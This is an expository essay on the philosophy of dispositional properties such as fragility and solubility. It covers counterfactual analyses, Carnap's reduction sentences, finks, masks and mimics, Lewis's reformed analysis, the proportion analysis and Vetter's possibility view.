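# Dispositional Properties and How They Are Inferred: From the Brittleness of Glass to Learning Agents

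## What is a dispositional property?

A dispositional property, or disposition, is a property that a thing has because of how it would behave in certain conditions, whether or not those conditions ever arise. Fragility is the standard example. A wine glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Other dispositions include the solubility of a sugar lump, the elasticity of a rubber band, and many traits of animals and people, such as a dog's aggression or a colleague's short temper. Philosophers also call such properties "powers", "capacities", "tendencies" or "abilities". A disposition ascription is a statement or judgement that a particular thing, called the bearer, has a particular disposition.

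Dispositions are puzzling because they seem to depend on things that may never happen. Suppose the wine glass and a steel cup have stood in the same cupboard for the same number of years. Neither has ever broken, but the glass would break much more easily if dropped. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), it seems that an object can have its dispositions without ever actually displaying them. The philosopher Nelson Goodman called dispositions "ethereal", a word that would not suit a glass's size or shape.

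The puzzle matters beyond glass because philosophers have analysed many other things as dispositions. On a dispositional theory of colour, a disc is yellow because it would cause a sensation of yellow in a person who looked at it. On a dispositional theory of value, something is good if people would value it under suitable conditions. There are similar theories of belief (believing that it is raining means, among other things, being ready to take an umbrella) and of ability (a person who would succeed in making tea if they tried is able to make it). *Dispositions* (Mumford, 1998) extends the list to basic physics, where an electron's mass, charge and spin also look like dispositions. Any difficulty in saying what fragility is will therefore likely recur in these theories.

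### Stimulus, manifestation and causal basis

The stimulus condition of a disposition is the circumstance that triggers it, such as being struck, and the manifestation is the resulting behaviour, such as breaking. In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle (1949) explained that to call glass brittle is to say that a blow or a strain, at any time, would make it fly into fragments. He explained people's habits in the same way. A habitual smoker need not be smoking now, but he is prone to smoke when he is not asleep, at dinner or at a funeral, and has not just put out his last pipe.

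When a fragile glass breaks, the blow is only part of the cause, since the same blow would not break a steel cup. In *Finkish Dispositions*, David Lewis (1997) used the term "causal basis" for the property of the glass that, together with the blow, would cause it to break. This is presumably some feature of the glass's molecular structure. Other fragile things may have different causal bases. A house of cards, for example, is fragile because of how the cards lean on one another.

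People can also know that a thing has a disposition long before anyone knows its basis. In *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems*, Kasirzadeh and McGeer give the example of a dog that has learned to sit on command. They presume that some standing feature of the dog's psychology, realised in its brain, is responsible for the sitting, but nobody yet has a satisfying theory of the details. Philosophers disagree about whether a disposition is the same thing as its causal basis or something further.

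Many of them take the basis to be a categorical property, meaning a property that concerns how a thing is and not what it would do. Shape is the usual example. The contrast is hard to define, as a dispute described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows. D. H. Mellor pointed out that if someone counted a triangle's corners correctly, the result would be three. If satisfying a "would" statement like this makes a property a disposition, then triangularity is a disposition too. Elizabeth Prior replied that under strange enough laws of nature, a correct method of counting could always give the wrong result, so being triangular does not by itself guarantee the answer. Philosophers still do not agree on what all categorical properties have in common.

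### Counterfactual conditionals

A counterfactual conditional states what would happen if something were the case, such as "if someone struck this glass, it would break". It differs from an "if" sentence about what is actually so, as in a well-known pair of examples from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019). "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is true, because somebody killed Kennedy. "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is, as far as anyone knows, false, because Oswald acted alone.

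Describing a disposition requires a "would" conditional, such as "if someone struck it, it would break." The material conditional used in logic is weaker and is true whenever its if-clause is false. Read that way, "if someone strikes it, it breaks" is true of everything that nobody ever strikes, so a cannonball that nobody ever strikes would count as fragile. In the 1930s, Rudolf Carnap tried to keep the material conditional and avoid this result. Under his rule for solubility, an object that someone has put into water is soluble if and only if it dissolves. The rule doesn't cover other objects, so it leaves open whether a sugar lump that is never put into water is soluble. Carnap accepted this, but many other philosophers did not, because the word "soluble" is meant to apply to just such cases.

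The most popular way of deciding whether a counterfactual is true goes back to Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, who both developed it around 1970. It uses possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might have been. The actual world is one of them. The counterfactual "if A were the case, C would be the case" is true if, among the worlds where A holds, C holds in all those closest to the actual world. For Lewis, "close" means similar. To find out whether a glass would break if someone dropped it, one considers worlds much like this one except that the glass falls. Worlds in which bubble wrap suddenly appears around it don't count because they are further away. Adding to the if-clause can therefore change whether the counterfactual is true. A dry match would light if someone struck it, but not if someone struck it in a room without oxygen, because the closest worlds where that happens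 are more distant ones in which the match stays unlit.

Which worlds count as close depends partly on the conversation. W. V. Quine imagined Caesar in command during the Korean War. It sounds right to say he would have used the atom bomb if we are discussing his ruthlessness, and catapults if we are discussing his weaponry. Some theorists prefer a rival account, also sensitive to context, on which the if-clause must guarantee the result in every relevant world, near or far. They explain the match example by saying that mentioning oxygen changes which worlds are relevant.

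Given this reading, the simplest proposal is that a thing is disposed to break when struck if and only if it would break if someone struck it. Ryle, Goodman and Quine all endorsed something similar. Finks, masks and mimics, which are ways of interfering with a disposition or its manifestation, pose problems for the proposal, but even its critics accept that dispositions and counterfactuals are closely linked.

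### Ordinary words and full descriptions

Philosophers call a disposition conventional if the word for it, such as "fragile", "soluble" or "flammable", specifies neither a stimulus nor a manifestation. The description of a canonical disposition specifies both, as in "disposed to break when struck".

The ordinary word for a disposition does not always make its stimulus and manifestation clear. Solubility in water is easy to describe, since the stimulus is being put into water and the manifestation is dissolving. Fragility is harder. Shattering and cracking presumably count as manifestations, but it is less clear whether splintering, breaking cleanly in two, or the collapse of a house of cards also count. Striking is a stimulus for fragility, and perhaps twisting and shaking are too. The speaker's context can settle some of these details. A person who says that arsenic is poisonous normally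 means poisonous to humans, so the stimulus is a human swallowing it.

Lewis dealt with this in two steps. He first translated the ordinary word into one or more full descriptions, then asked what those descriptions mean. Philosophers can therefore debate whether counterfactuals can explain dispositions at all without first settling whether shaking is a stimulus for fragility.

### Single-track and multi-track dispositions

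A single-track disposition has one stimulus-manifestation pair, and a multi-track disposition has several. Ryle counted brittleness and the smoking habit as single-track because they show themselves in nearly the same way each time. Hardness is multi-track because a hard object resists deformation, gives out a sharp sound when struck, hurts a person who bumps into it and makes a rubber ball bounce, among indefinitely many other effects.

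Ryle thought that most of people's interesting dispositions are like hardness in this respect. Jane Austen had to describe what the heroine of *Pride and Prejudice* did, said, thought and felt in many situations to show her particular pride, because that pride does not consist of any single type of action. The same is true of belief. Ryle describes a skater who says the ice will bear his weight, but who keeps to the edge of the pond, calls his children away from the middle and watches the life-belts. His statement is one manifestation of the belief that the ice is safe, but the others are missing, so an observer who relied on the statement alone would misjudge him.

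A long list of stimuli is not enough to make a disposition multi-track. Arsenic might harm a human, a dog or a bird that swallowed it, but being poisonous to humans and being poisonous to dogs are different dispositions, and speakers use the word "poisonous" for different ones on different occasions. Electric charge is a better example of a multi-track disposition, because an electron is disposed to experience different forces at different distances from another charge. Most metaphysicians accept multi-track dispositions for reasons like this, though E. J. Lowe denied that there could be any. If striking, twisting and shaking are all stimuli for fragility, then fragility is plausibly multi-track too, and Ryle's model of brittleness was less simple than he supposed.

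### Strength and robustness

Dispositions also come in degrees, and Kasirzadeh and McGeer distinguish two ways they vary. The strength of a disposition is how likely the manifestation is under the relevant stimulus conditions. Its robustness is how wide a range of conditions would produce the manifestation. In their example, a dog that reliably sits when its master tells it to, but ignores the same command from anyone else, has a strong but not robust disposition to sit on command. Robustness can vary along several dimensions. A dog might obey in all weathers but only when the command is spoken, or obey anyone but refuse to sit in a puddle.

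The strength and robustness of a disposition are both different from how often it shows. A trained dog may sit several times a day while a vase never breaks, yet the vase may have the stronger disposition, because a hard knock would almost certainly break it, while the dog sometimes disobeys. The dog sits more often than the vase breaks only because it hears commands more often than the vase is knocked.

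The strength of a disposition is easily confused with its robustness. Suppose a dog sits for 95 out of 100 commands from its master and for none out of 100 from strangers. Overall, the dog obeys slightly less than half the time, which is a poor guide to what it will do for anyone. Someone who had only watched the dog with its master would have a good estimate of the strength of its disposition in that setting, but no evidence about its robustness.

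How strong or robust a disposition must be before people ascribe it depends on what they want the ascription for. An owner can fairly call a dog well-trained if it obeys the owner, since strangers do not have to manage it. A parent with a small child may still count a usually calm dog as aggressive, because even a low probability of a bite is too high. Kasirzadeh and McGeer do not think this flexibility makes ascriptions arbitrary. They compare ascriptions to the load capacity of an elevator, because people use both to judge what they can rely on in the circumstances they are likely to meet. Ascriptions also direct attention to the underlying features, known or unknown, that explain the behaviour.

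### Brittle and fragile

Philosophers often use "brittle" and "fragile" interchangeably. Ryle's account of brittleness, as a liability to fly into pieces when struck or strained, fits fragility equally well. In materials science, "brittle" has a narrower meaning. According to UNSW's *Brittle fracture*, a university teaching page, a brittle fracture is one with little or no plastic deformation before the material fails. Plastic deformation is a change of shape that remains after the load is gone, like the bend in a paper clip. Lewandowski's *Brittleness* adds that a brittle fracture takes much less energy than a ductile one, in which the material stretches or bends before it breaks. DoITPoMS's *Ductile failure*, another teaching page, explains that a ductile part gives warning because it deforms visibly while the crack grows slowly, whereas a crack in a brittle part can spread too fast for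 anyone to replace the part.

"Brittle" describes the way a thing breaks, and "fragile" describes how little it takes to break it. A thick ceramic block is brittle, but it may need a sledgehammer to break it. A house of cards is fragile because a breath can knock it down, even though the cards are not brittle. A wine glass is both, which may be why the two words are easy to confuse. Brittleness also varies with conditions. Glasses and ceramics are usually brittle, but normally ductile metals can also be brittle in some circumstances, so a steel part that would ordinarily bend may snap.

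## Does "fragile" just mean "would break if struck"?

### Carnap's reduction sentences

In *Testability and Meaning* (1936–37), Carnap asked whether anyone could define words like "fragile" and "soluble" using only words for a test and its result, such as "strike" and "break". The obvious first definition, that x is fragile if and only if x breaks whenever someone strikes it, fails because a material conditional is true whenever its if-clause is false. A cannonball that no one ever strikes would therefore count as fragile.

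Carnap's example was a wooden match that he had completely burnt the day before. The match had never been in water and now never could be, so defining "soluble" as "dissolves whenever it is put in water" makes the match soluble, although wood does not dissolve. Defining "insoluble" as "stays whole whenever it is put in water" would make the match insoluble as well.

His solution was to move the test to the front of the sentence:

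- Failed definition: x is soluble if and only if (if x goes into water, x dissolves).
- Reduction sentence: if x goes into water, then (x is soluble if and only if x dissolves).

"x goes into water" is false for the burnt match. This makes the bracketed part of the failed definition true, so the match counts as soluble. The reduction sentence as a whole is also true, but it would be true whether or not the match is soluble, so we can't use it to infer that the match is soluble or that it isn't.

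Carnap called the untested cases a "region of indeterminateness" and thought that scientific laws could shrink it. One such law is that two bodies of the same substance are either both soluble or both insoluble. Other pieces of wood have been in water without dissolving, so the burnt match is insoluble. But if no sample of a substance has ever been in water, the word "soluble" still neither applies nor fails to apply to it.

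This remedy works less well for fragility, because two pieces of the same glass can differ in how easily they break. Glassblowers, for example, anneal a new joint to make it less fragile. Carnap also allowed several reduction sentences for one word. For example, people can measure an electric current either by the heat it produces or by how far it moves a magnetic needle. Together, such sentences imply that the two methods agree. That is reasonable for currents, but a sentence about striking and another about twisting would imply that nothing survives a twist but breaks when struck, and many things do.

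### The simple conditional analysis

By the late 1950s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers widely accepted that no definition built from material conditionals would work. The simple conditional analysis, which is the general form of the proposal that Ryle, Goodman and Quine favoured, uses a counterfactual instead:

**x is disposed to M when C if and only if x would M if C.**

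Here M is the manifestation and C is the stimulus condition. The "if and only if" combines two claims. The first is that if a glass is disposed to break when struck, it would break if someone struck it. The second is that, conversely, if the glass would break if someone struck it, it is disposed to break when struck. A single counterexample to either claim defeats the analysis.

*On Two Recent Defenses of The Simple Conditional Analysis of Disposition-Ascriptions* points out that the conditional mentions only two possible events, a blow and a breakage. If the conditional analysis were correct, philosophers could explain beliefs, colours or values as dispositions without adding any mysterious property to the world.

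### Finks

The best-known counterexample comes from the philosopher C. B. Martin, who published it in 1994 after it had circulated by word of mouth for years. A wire is "live" if it is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. Martin imagined a dead wire attached to a machine, the electro-fink, which detects any contact with a conductor and instantly makes the wire live for as long as the contact lasts. If a conductor touched this wire, it would conduct, so the conditional is true. But while nothing is touching the wire, it is dead and lacks the disposition. The conditional can therefore be true of something that doesn't have the disposition.

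The machine can also run on a reverse cycle, in which the wire is live but the machine makes it dead the moment a conductor touches it. The wire has the disposition, yet it would not conduct if a conductor touched it. This is a counterexample to the claim that whenever a thing has a disposition, the matching conditional is true.

One objection concerns timing. If the reverse-cycle machine takes a moment to act, some current will flow first, and the conditional is true after all. If it acts with no delay, the example involves a strange kind of causation, and perhaps people shouldn't trust their intuitions about it. Letting the machine detect the conductor before contact doesn't help, because when people ask what would happen if a conductor touched the wire at noon, they normally hold fixed what actually happened before noon, when there was no approaching conductor to detect.

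In *Finkish Dispositions*, Lewis answered that many manifestations take time. Suppose the relevant manifestation is enough current, for long enough, to electrocute someone, rather than any flow of current at all. The machine then only has to cut the current before that happens, which an ordinary fast circuit-breaker can do. Breaking a glass also takes time, because tiny cracks have to build up.

Another objection is that the wire and machine together have a more complicated disposition, to be live and to stop being live on contact, and that people go wrong by considering only the first half. Lewis replied with a sorcerer fond of a certain fragile glass. The sorcerer does nothing to the glass until someone strikes it, but is resolved to cast a spell at that instant that changes the glass so that it does not break. Until then, it is an exact duplicate of every other glass from the same production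 line. Those glasses are disposed to break when struck, so Lewis concluded that this one is too. Its protection comes from the sorcerer's dispositions, not its own. His reply assumes that exact duplicates under the same laws of nature have the same dispositions, which some philosophers reject.

Finks also affect theories that rely on dispositions. Saul Kripke imagined "killer yellow", a shade that would instantly kill anyone who saw it. No one would ever have a sensation of yellow from a disc of this colour, which seems to contradict the view that being yellow is a disposition to cause that sensation. Lewis thought the view could still be true, because the disc keeps its disposition to affect viewers as they were before they looked, and the viewer loses a disposition by looking.

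### Masks

A mask blocks a disposition's manifestation without removing the disposition. The standard example, which goes back to Mark Johnston in 1992, is a fragile glass protected by packing. If someone struck the packed glass, it would not break, although its structure would be unchanged. In Alexander Bird's 1998 example, a person who has taken an antidote would survive swallowing a poison, although it is still poisonous. Both cases are counterexamples to the claim that having the disposition implies the conditional, as is the reverse-cycle electro-fink.

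Bird (2004), in *Antidotes all the way down?*, explained how the two kinds of interference differ. A disposition normally shows itself because its causal basis is present and the surroundings are suitable. A fink removes the causal basis, whereas a mask, which Bird calls an antidote, disturbs the surroundings. A mask can therefore be in place long before the stimulus. People pack a glass days before a move, and a patient can take an antidote before the poison, so the objection about timing does not apply to masks.

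Masks are also much more common than electro-finks. People wrap glasses in paper because the glasses are fragile, and it would be odd to say that the wrapping stops them from being fragile. Since masks seem to be part of everyday life, a defender of the simple analysis cannot dismiss them as fantasy.

### Mimics

A mimic produces a disposition's manifestation in a thing that lacks the disposition. Lewis's example, which he credited more or less to Daniel Nolan, is the Hater of Styrofoam. A styrofoam dish makes a distinctive sound when struck. The Hater hears the sound, cannot bear it, and tears the dish apart. The dish would therefore end up broken if struck, although most people would not call it fragile. If the dish also lacks the disposition to break when struck, the case is a counterexample to the claim that anything that would break if struck has that disposition.

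Lewis thought the case showed something about the meaning of the word "fragile", not about dispositions in general. Fragile things usually break by a direct and standard process, and "fragile" seems to require that process, or at least to suggest it. Other words, such as "lethal", do not. HIV mostly kills by weakening the body's defences so that other infections become fatal, and people still call it a lethal virus. On this view, the dish near the Hater is disposed to end up broken when struck, as the simple analysis implies, but it is not fragile, because "fragile" means something narrower.

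According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the more common reaction is that the dish plainly has no disposition to break when struck. The Hater is a weaker counterexample than the electro-fink or the packed glass, since it works only if "break" covers every way of ending up in pieces.

### Is the packed glass disposed to break?

The conditional analysis is widely considered false, according to *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised*. Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen disagree, arguing that the critics have misdescribed the cases. In their view, the packed glass is disposed to break when struck *without packing*, but not simply when struck. The corresponding conditionals match these descriptions, since the glass would break if someone struck it without the packing but not if someone struck it as it is. Likewise, the live wire on the reverse cycle is disposed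 to conduct only when a conductor touches it without the machine present.

The simple analysis seems to imply that packing a glass stops it being fragile. Choi avoids this result in *The simple vs. reformed conditional analysis of dispositions* by translating "fragile" differently. If Lewis can say that "fragile" refers to a particular way of breaking, then a defender of the simple analysis can say that it also refers to a particular kind of blow, one without finks or masks. The packed glass would break under that kind of blow, so it is still fragile. Choi can then treat finks, masks and mimics in the same way without changing the simple analysis.

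In *Minkish dispositions*, Hájek agrees that the sorcerer's glass is not disposed to break when struck, because it is disposed to turn into a sturdy glass instead. He compares it to a match, which is disposed to light in a kitchen full of oxygen but not in a vacuum. But he thinks the glass is plainly fragile. He concludes that "disposed to break when struck", a phrase hardly anyone uses outside philosophy, is a poor translation of "fragile". On this view, the simple analysis of the technical phrase survives the fink cases but does not capture the ordinary word.

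Bird raised a difficulty for putting "no antidote" into the stimulus. Poisons kill in different ways, and an antidote to one is often useless against another. Suppose "poisonous" means disposed to kill anyone who has taken no antidote to any poison. A person takes dimercaprol, an antidote to arsenic, and then dies from a cobra bite. The venom killed this person because it was poisonous, but the definition cannot support that explanation, since the victim had taken an antidote. Restricting the clause to antidotes that work against cobra venom would fix the example, but "poisonous" would then stand for a different property in each kind of poison, and nobody could list every possible antidote even to one of them.

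David Manley and Ryan Wasserman raised a different objection in 2008. They called Choi and Gundersen's approach "getting specific" and argued that no amount of specificity is enough. Vetter, in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*, sets out their argument. Suppose that in some conversation "fragile" means disposed to break when dropped on Earth from one metre, through air, onto a surface of a certain hardness. Now take a concrete block that survives enormous forces but has an Achilles' heel. If it lands on one particular corner, at just the right angle and with just the right force, a chain reaction breaks it apart. If the drop specified by "fragile" happened to be exactly that one, the block would count as fragile, although nobody would call it that.

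In the reverse case, a delicate crystal glass would survive only one very specific kind of drop. If "fragile" happened to mean "would break in that kind of drop", the glass would not count as fragile. Both cases involve ordinary drops, with no packing, machine or sorcerer, so a rule that excludes outside interference does not exclude them.

Defenders of the definition can reply that the concrete block does not break in the way "fragile" requires, because a freak chain reaction is hardly the direct and standard way for things to break. This reply does not help with the crystal glass, which stays whole.

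A more general reply is that counterexamples refute particular definitions, not every definition of the same form. Edmund Gettier's cases showed that knowledge is not just justified true belief, but they left open whether some other list of conditions could define it. Similarly, the block and the crystal glass may rule out one choice of conditional without ruling out a better one. Manley and Wasserman's argument also assumes that when a conditional's if-clause is true, what actually happens settles whether the conditional is true. An analysis could avoid this assumption by using a conditional that works differently.

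The general reply is logically correct, but it does not supply the better conditional. That conditional would have to count the crystal glass as fragile even though it would survive one particular drop, and the block as sturdy even though one particular drop would break it. It seems to matter how many kinds of drop would break a thing, which is the idea behind Manley and Wasserman's own proposal, the proportion analysis.

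Chance causes a similar problem without any special corners. Hájek describes an ordinary glass with a 90% chance of breaking when someone strikes it. Suppose someone strikes it and it survives. Then it is false that the glass would break if struck, yet it was fragile and survived by luck. In *On dispositional masks*, Turyn uses chance to argue against making the if-clause more specific. Even if the clause fixed the height of the drop, the hardness of the floor and everything else, the glass might still have some chance of surviving if the laws of nature are not deterministic.

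### "Other things being equal"

Another way to save the simple analysis is to add a clause, so that a fragile thing is one that would break if someone struck it, *other things being equal*. Packing, antidotes and sorcerers are cases where other things are not equal. People speak this way all the time, and the clause seems to cover interferers that nobody has thought of yet.

Martin objected that the clause makes the definition empty or circular. If it means only "provided nothing prevents the breakage", then a steel cup is fragile too, since it would also break if someone struck it and nothing, including the strength of the steel, prevented the breakage. To exclude the cup, the clause has to rule out packing and spells but not the cup's own toughness. The natural way to do this is to say that nothing may interfere with the thing's *fragility*, but then the definition of "fragile" contains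 the word it is meant to define.

*On Two Recent Defenses of The Simple Conditional Analysis of Disposition-Ascriptions* extends this objection to Choi and Gundersen. Choi needs a list of the finks, masks and mimics that a fragility-specific blow excludes, and he admits that such a list is hard to draw up. The items on it seem to have nothing in common except that they interfere with fragility. Gundersen instead says that a counterfactual only requires the stimulus and manifestation to go together in standard, or sufficiently nearby, environments. He believes there is an objective fact about which environments these are, but he does not say how to identify them. His definition is therefore vague unless he explains "standard", and explaining it as the conditions in which fragile things break risks making the definition circular.

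Stephen Mumford suggested replacing the clause with a reference to ideal conditions, partly because the number of possible masks is infinite. Manley and Wasserman answered that this would make almost everything disposed to do whatever it could do. In Turyn's example, a sheet of paper would break when dropped if conditions were ideal for its breaking, but that does not make it fragile. "Ideal" therefore has to mean ideal for testing fragility rather than for causing breakage, which again risks making the definition circular.

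A stricter approach is to specify exactly what must stay equal, without mentioning fragility. One candidate is the glass's whole intrinsic character, meaning everything about how it is in itself. A fragile thing would then be one that would break if struck while its intrinsic character stayed the same. This rules out the sorcerer's interference, because his spell works by changing the glass. But in *Finkish Dispositions*, Lewis showed that this condition holds too much fixed. A glass that did not change at all would not bend, vibrate or crack, so it could not break.

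Mellor (2000), in *The Semantics and Ontology of Dispositions*, accepted the circularity and argued that it is harmless. To handle finks, he proposed that a fragile thing is one that would break if someone stressed it and it stayed fragile. He called such statements "reduction sentences" after Carnap's, although his use counterfactuals and Carnap's used material conditionals. People can still learn from them that fragile things will break under a sudden light stress if they stay fragile. Mellor also pointed out that physicists explain force and mass partly in terms of each other, yet people learn both.

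Masks need a separate condition, because a glass can stay fragile and still not break when dropped. In Mellor's example, the glass softens the floor as it lands. He therefore required the circumstances to be suitable, which excludes the softened floor. He did not think anyone had to list the suitable circumstances, as long as they are common enough that people can, in practice, safely infer that a fragile thing would break if dropped.

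This is a good answer to the charge that the clause makes "fragile" useless, since people do learn the word without a list of masks and rely on it successfully. It is a weaker answer for anyone who wanted the analysis to explain dispositions away. Mellor drew this consequence for Ryle, who hoped to show that statements about mental dispositions do not report facts about a hidden mental state. If the conditional includes "and it did not cease to be fragile", then "it is still fragile" must state a fact in its own right, and so must "she still believes it". Lewis's reformed analysis is meant to avoid this by requiring the glass to keep the causal basis of its fragility, which can be described without the word "fragile".

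## Which definition survives the counterexamples?

Any replacement for the simple conditional analysis has to handle three of its counterexamples: the live wire that Martin's machine on its reverse cycle would make dead on contact, the fragile glass in packing, and the styrofoam dish within earshot of the Hater. Most philosophers think the wire is disposed to conduct when touched and the glass to break when struck, but that the dish is not disposed to break when struck. The simple analysis implies the opposite in each case.

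### Lewis's reformed analysis

Lewis's remedy in *Finkish Dispositions* was to put the causal basis into the conditional. Slightly simplified, his definition is:

**x is disposed to M when C if and only if one of x's intrinsic properties, B, is such that, if C occurred and x kept B for long enough, C and B would together cause x to M.**

An intrinsic property is one that a thing has regardless of its surroundings. The live wire has a suitable one, perhaps its free electrons. Under the definition, the wire counts as live because it would conduct if a conductor touched it and it kept this property, even though the machine would in fact remove the property. A dead wire on the machine's ordinary cycle does not count as live, because it would gain the property only when a conductor touched it.

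Adding to an if-clause can change whether a counterfactual is true. Lewis relies on this to answer the worry that it is odd to suppose the wire keeps a property the machine would certainly remove. The wire would not conduct if a conductor touched it, but it would if a conductor touched it and the wire kept the property.

Lewis reached this wording by trying weaker versions. One required only that x would M if C occurred and x kept B. That version would wrongly count a sturdy blue cup as fragile if a sorcerer would make it fragile at the moment of a blow. The cup would break if someone struck it and it stayed blue, so its colour could serve as B. Lewis therefore required B to help cause the breakage.

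Even that is not enough. If breaking takes two properties, and a cup has one and would gain the other when struck, the property it already has would be part of the cause of its breaking, although the cup is not yet fragile. Lewis's full definition therefore requires the blow and B to be a complete cause of the breaking, as far as the cup's intrinsic properties go.

The definition does not help with the packed glass. Packing does not change the glass's molecular structure, so if someone struck the glass and it kept that structure, it still would not break. Lewis suggested describing the stimulus more fully in such cases. For example, a poison is disposed to kill a person who swallows it *without its antidote*. We could instead say that the antidote masks a simpler disposition, but Lewis suspected that the two descriptions differ only in how they record the same facts.

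According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this reply conflicts with Lewis's own argument about the sorcerer's glass, which assumed that exact duplicates have the same dispositions. An unpacked duplicate of the packed glass is disposed to break when struck, so the packed glass should be too, but Lewis's definition implies that it is not.

The styrofoam dish has the reverse problem, because Lewis's definition counts it as disposed to break when struck. The dish would keep the microstructure that produces its sound until the Hater arrived, so the blow and the microstructure would together cause the breakage. Lewis accepted this result because he thought that "fragile" means something narrower than that. His definition alone therefore solves only the problem of finks. Handling masks requires changes to the stimulus, and handling mimics requires changes to the manifestation. These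 changes will differ from one disposition to another.

In *Lewis’ conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised*, Markus Schlosser tries to build a more general solution into the definition. He replaces the requirement that x keeps B with the requirement that having B and undergoing the stimulus affect each other only by jointly producing the manifestation. The reverse-cycle machine violates this independence because the touch itself leads to the loss of B. Schlosser argues that people who call a glass fragile assume a similar independence between the blow and the breakage, for example that the blow would not prompt a sorcerer to coat the glass.

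Kroll (2017), in *Teleological Dispositions*, considers a version of Lewis's definition that refers to a process. On this version, if the stimulus occurred and x kept B, a process would begin that would end in the manifestation unless something outside the process interfered. This works well for poison, which starts to damage the organs before the antidote stops it, but less well for the packed glass, because bubble wrap may prevent the glass from even starting to break.

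Kroll also gives a counterexample in which, for two seconds, anyone who struck the concrete block would by coincidence hit its weak spot with exactly the right force, though nobody is there to strike it. The block does not become disposed to shatter for those two seconds, but the revised definition implies that it does. This is because the definition depends only on what happens in the closest worlds, which may be an accident.

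### Dispositions that might not show

Lewis's definition also fails in much more ordinary cases. Hájek calls a disposition "minkish" if a thing has it but *might* not display it when the stimulus occurs. Examples include the fragility of the glass with a 90% chance of breaking and that of a glass with a strong spot covering, say, a tenth of its surface. It is false that the second glass would break if struck, because the blow might land on the strong spot.

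Changing "would break" to "would probably break" does not solve the problem. Suppose the chance of breaking is close to 0 if the blow lands on the strong spot and close to 1 if it lands anywhere else. The claim that the glass would probably break if someone struck it is still false, because the blow might land on the strong spot.

Lewis's definition fails too. Suppose someone strikes the glass that has a 90% chance of breaking, and it survives by luck, with its molecular structure unchanged. Because the glass did not break, none of its properties joined with the blow to cause a breakage, so Lewis's definition implies that it was never disposed to break. Hájek suspects that most fragile glasses, and perhaps all, are minkishly fragile.

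Some philosophers hold that there is always a fact about how a chancy process would have turned out, even if nobody can know it. They can resist the argument only if nobody has struck the glass, because once someone has, the result is known. Lewis rejected the principle behind their view.

Hájek adds that a disposition does not have to make its manifestation likely. In a conversation that contrasts rattlesnakes with more docile snakes, the claim that rattlesnakes are disposed to attack when provoked may be true even if they do so less than half the time. This suggests that a definition should be based on how often the manifestation would occur, with the required frequency depending on the conversation.

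### The proportion analysis

In *On linking dispositions and conditionals* (2008), Manley and Wasserman listed five problems for conditional analyses in addition to finks and masks. One is comparison. People say that one glass is more fragile than another, but if both would break when struck, a single conditional cannot express the difference. Another is that some dispositions seem to have no stimulus. Their own definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, amounts to this:

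**x is disposed to M when C if and only if, in a suitable proportion of C-cases, x would M.**

A C-case is a situation in which C occurs, specified in every detail that is causally relevant to the manifestation. For a glass, those details include the force and angle of the blow, the temperature, any packing around the glass, and whether a sorcerer is present. The stimulus and the conversational context determine which proportion is suitable.

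The proportion analysis gives the usual answer in all three test cases. The live wire would conduct in most cases where a conductor touches it, because few of those cases include a reverse-cycle machine. The packed glass would break in the many cases where it is struck without packing. The dish would survive most blows, because the Hater is usually not there. The analysis also handles the glass with a strong spot. On this analysis, one thing is more disposed to break than another if it would break in a larger proportion of cases.

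Suppose that, out of 10,000 ways of being struck, a glass would break in 9,200 and a steel bar in 3. If the suitable proportion is at least half, the glass is disposed to break when struck and the bar is not.

Now suppose that 500 of the 10,000 cases include packing, and that the glass would survive all of those. It would then break in 9,200 of the 9,500 cases without packing, or about 97%. Keeping that rate fixed, the result depends on how common packing is:

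| Share of cases with packing | Cases in which the glass would break | At least half? |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9,200 of 10,000 | Yes |
| 40% | 5,811 of 10,000 | Yes |
| 60% | 3,874 of 10,000 | No |
| 95% | 484 of 10,000 | No |

The glass itself is the same in every row. If packing also protects the steel bar, the glass still breaks about 3,000 times as often as the bar in every row. But whether the glass counts as disposed to break at all depends on the mix of cases. Giving the packed cases more weight has the same effect as adding more of them.

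Kroll argues that this problem arises for a real object, the computer processor. A processor is disposed to overheat when it runs many demanding processes, which is why computers have fans and heatsinks. Anyone able to build such a processor would also know that it needs cooling, so in nearly all the relevant cases something is cooling it. The processor has the disposition even though it overheats in only a tiny proportion of those cases.

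Kroll thinks the processor is still disposed to overheat when the fans are running. On this view, saying that the fans remove the disposition confuses the processor with the whole computer, which is not disposed to overheat. A more promising reply is to give extra weight to cases without cooling, but the weighting then plays the same role as a clause about normal conditions, a difficulty Kroll credits to Troy Cross. Explaining why uncooled processors and unpacked glasses should count for more carries the same risk of circularity.

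Counting cases may also fail to show that a glass would break in more of them than a steel bar would. The number of possible cases is infinite, and infinite sets can be the same size even when one seems much larger. For example, a line contains as many points between 1 and 2 metres as between 2 and 100 metres, because the formula y = 98x − 96 pairs each point x in the short stretch with exactly one point y in the long one.

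Manley and Wasserman noted that a measure such as length can replace counting. The stretches are 1 metre and 98 metres long, so the second is larger in an obvious sense. They suggested that physics might supply a similar measure for possible cases, but were not confident that it would.

Different measures can also give different proportions. Suppose a glass breaks whenever it falls from more than 25 centimetres, and consider falls of up to one metre. If all heights count equally, the glass breaks in 75% of cases. Without air resistance, landing speed is proportional to the square root of height, so a 25-centimetre fall ends at half the speed of a one-metre fall. If all landing speeds count equally, the glass breaks in only 50% of cases. Both measures are reasonable, and the meaning of "fragile" doesn't determine which to use.

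### Vetter's possibility view

Vetter (2014), in *Dispositions without Conditionals*, drops the stimulus from the definition. On her view, a disposition is identified by its manifestation alone, and having the disposition depends on what *can* happen. Fragility, for example, is the disposition to break, and a fragile thing is one that can break easily.

Part of her evidence is linguistic. Words ending in "-able" and "-ible" usually name only a manifestation, and dictionaries explain them with "can" or "capable of" rather than "would if". Her view also suits dispositions with no obvious stimulus, such as a person's disposition to stutter or a drainpipe's disposition to leak, examples she quotes from Michael Fara. It also removes the need to list all the knocks, twists and temperature changes that might break a fragile thing.

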